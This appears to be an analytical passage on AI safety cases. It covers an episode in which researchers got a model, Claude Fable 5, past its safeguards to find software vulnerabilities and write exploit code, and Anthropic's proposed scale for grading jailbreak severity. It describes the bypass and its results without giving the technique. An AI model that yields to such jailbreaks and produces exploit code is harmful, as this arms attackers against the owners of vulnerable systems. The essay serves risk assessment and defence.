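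On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

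Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the Amazon report, denied that there had been a jailbreak. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that more than 100 security experts called for the government to rescind the order.

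The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a safety margin, narrow if it unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unblocks a whole class of them. It classed Amazon's bypass as minor. If a jailbreak is any input that gets output the safeguards were set to block, the researchers did find one, though it didn't necessarily make anyone more dangerous.

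Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to measure uplift, and Anthropic's case looks strong for the reported vulnerabilities. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers asked for. Weaker models could match those answers even if the same technique would have got much more out of Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the model, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

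The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier against the reported technique. The episode took less than the month that Clymer's hypothetical company allows itself. For most of that time, however, the model was safe from the technique only because it was unavailable to everyone, including legitimate users.

The bypass doesn't contradict the bug-bounty programme's result, which was that testers found no universal jailbreak in a thousand hours. That is evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find minor or narrow ones. A developer who wants a safety case to cover those as well has to count them in the tests.

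### Grading jailbreaks

The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justify an emergency response. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that rates jailbreaks on four axes. It was developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
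| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
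| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale is like adding logarithms, so it roughly multiplies the underlying factors. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no patch is likely soon, but can't lower it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

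Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe then if it had made a model find the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score zero.

This score is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds, but a poor measure of total risk. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower score even though attackers have more help than before. The score can also rise suddenly, because a broad, powerful jailbreak gets no points for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and full points once someone posts it online.

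The three criteria Ferreira lists for the Frontier Model Forum's rating system, proposed on November 10, closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes. Shared scales like these should help companies and governments agree on what to repair first. However, a safety case must also account for how often attackers find jailbreaks of each grade, because expected harm depends on frequency as well as severity.

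The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports in one place and assess their severity itself. It also proposes monthly meetings at which CAISI, the National Security Agency and model providers would review whether attackers or defenders are gaining ground. Independent grading seems worthwhile, since a company that grades jailbreaks of its own products has an interest in low scores.

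### Harms for which one success is too many

An argument from attacker cost can be enough for most fraud, harassment and routine computer crime. Each success does limited damage, which victims or insurers can often repair, and making jailbreaks harder to get reduces the total damage even if some attackers still succeed. The estimates also don't have to be right the first time, because the provider can see from fraud reports if losses are higher than expected and tighten its safeguards.

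Nobody can correct an estimate this way for an attack that could kill a very large number of people. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that attackers with 10,000 hours have at most a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The discovery rate then has to be at most one per million hours. Showing this takes about three million hours of testing without finding one, or 1,500 people working full-time for a year. The result would apply only to attackers whose skills and tools are no better than the testers'.

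A developer might still be able to make the argument for biological weapons if a novice needs the model's help throughout a project that lasts months. A single jailbreak would then not be enough for an attack, and the provider would have time to notice and intervene. The argument would depend mainly on how difficult the project is and how quickly the provider responds, and less on how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. It fails if the attacker needs only a few answers from the model. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave harms that happen faster than a provider can respond as an open problem. An attack on a power grid could meet both conditions.

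For capabilities like these, a developer must either hold the model back or have a safeguard that works even if attackers find a jailbreak, such as removing the knowledge from the training data or giving access only to vetted users. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Clymer's hypothetical company likewise does not release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. Holding a model back before release is much easier than withdrawing it afterward, which, as in June, cuts off every customer who has come to depend on it.
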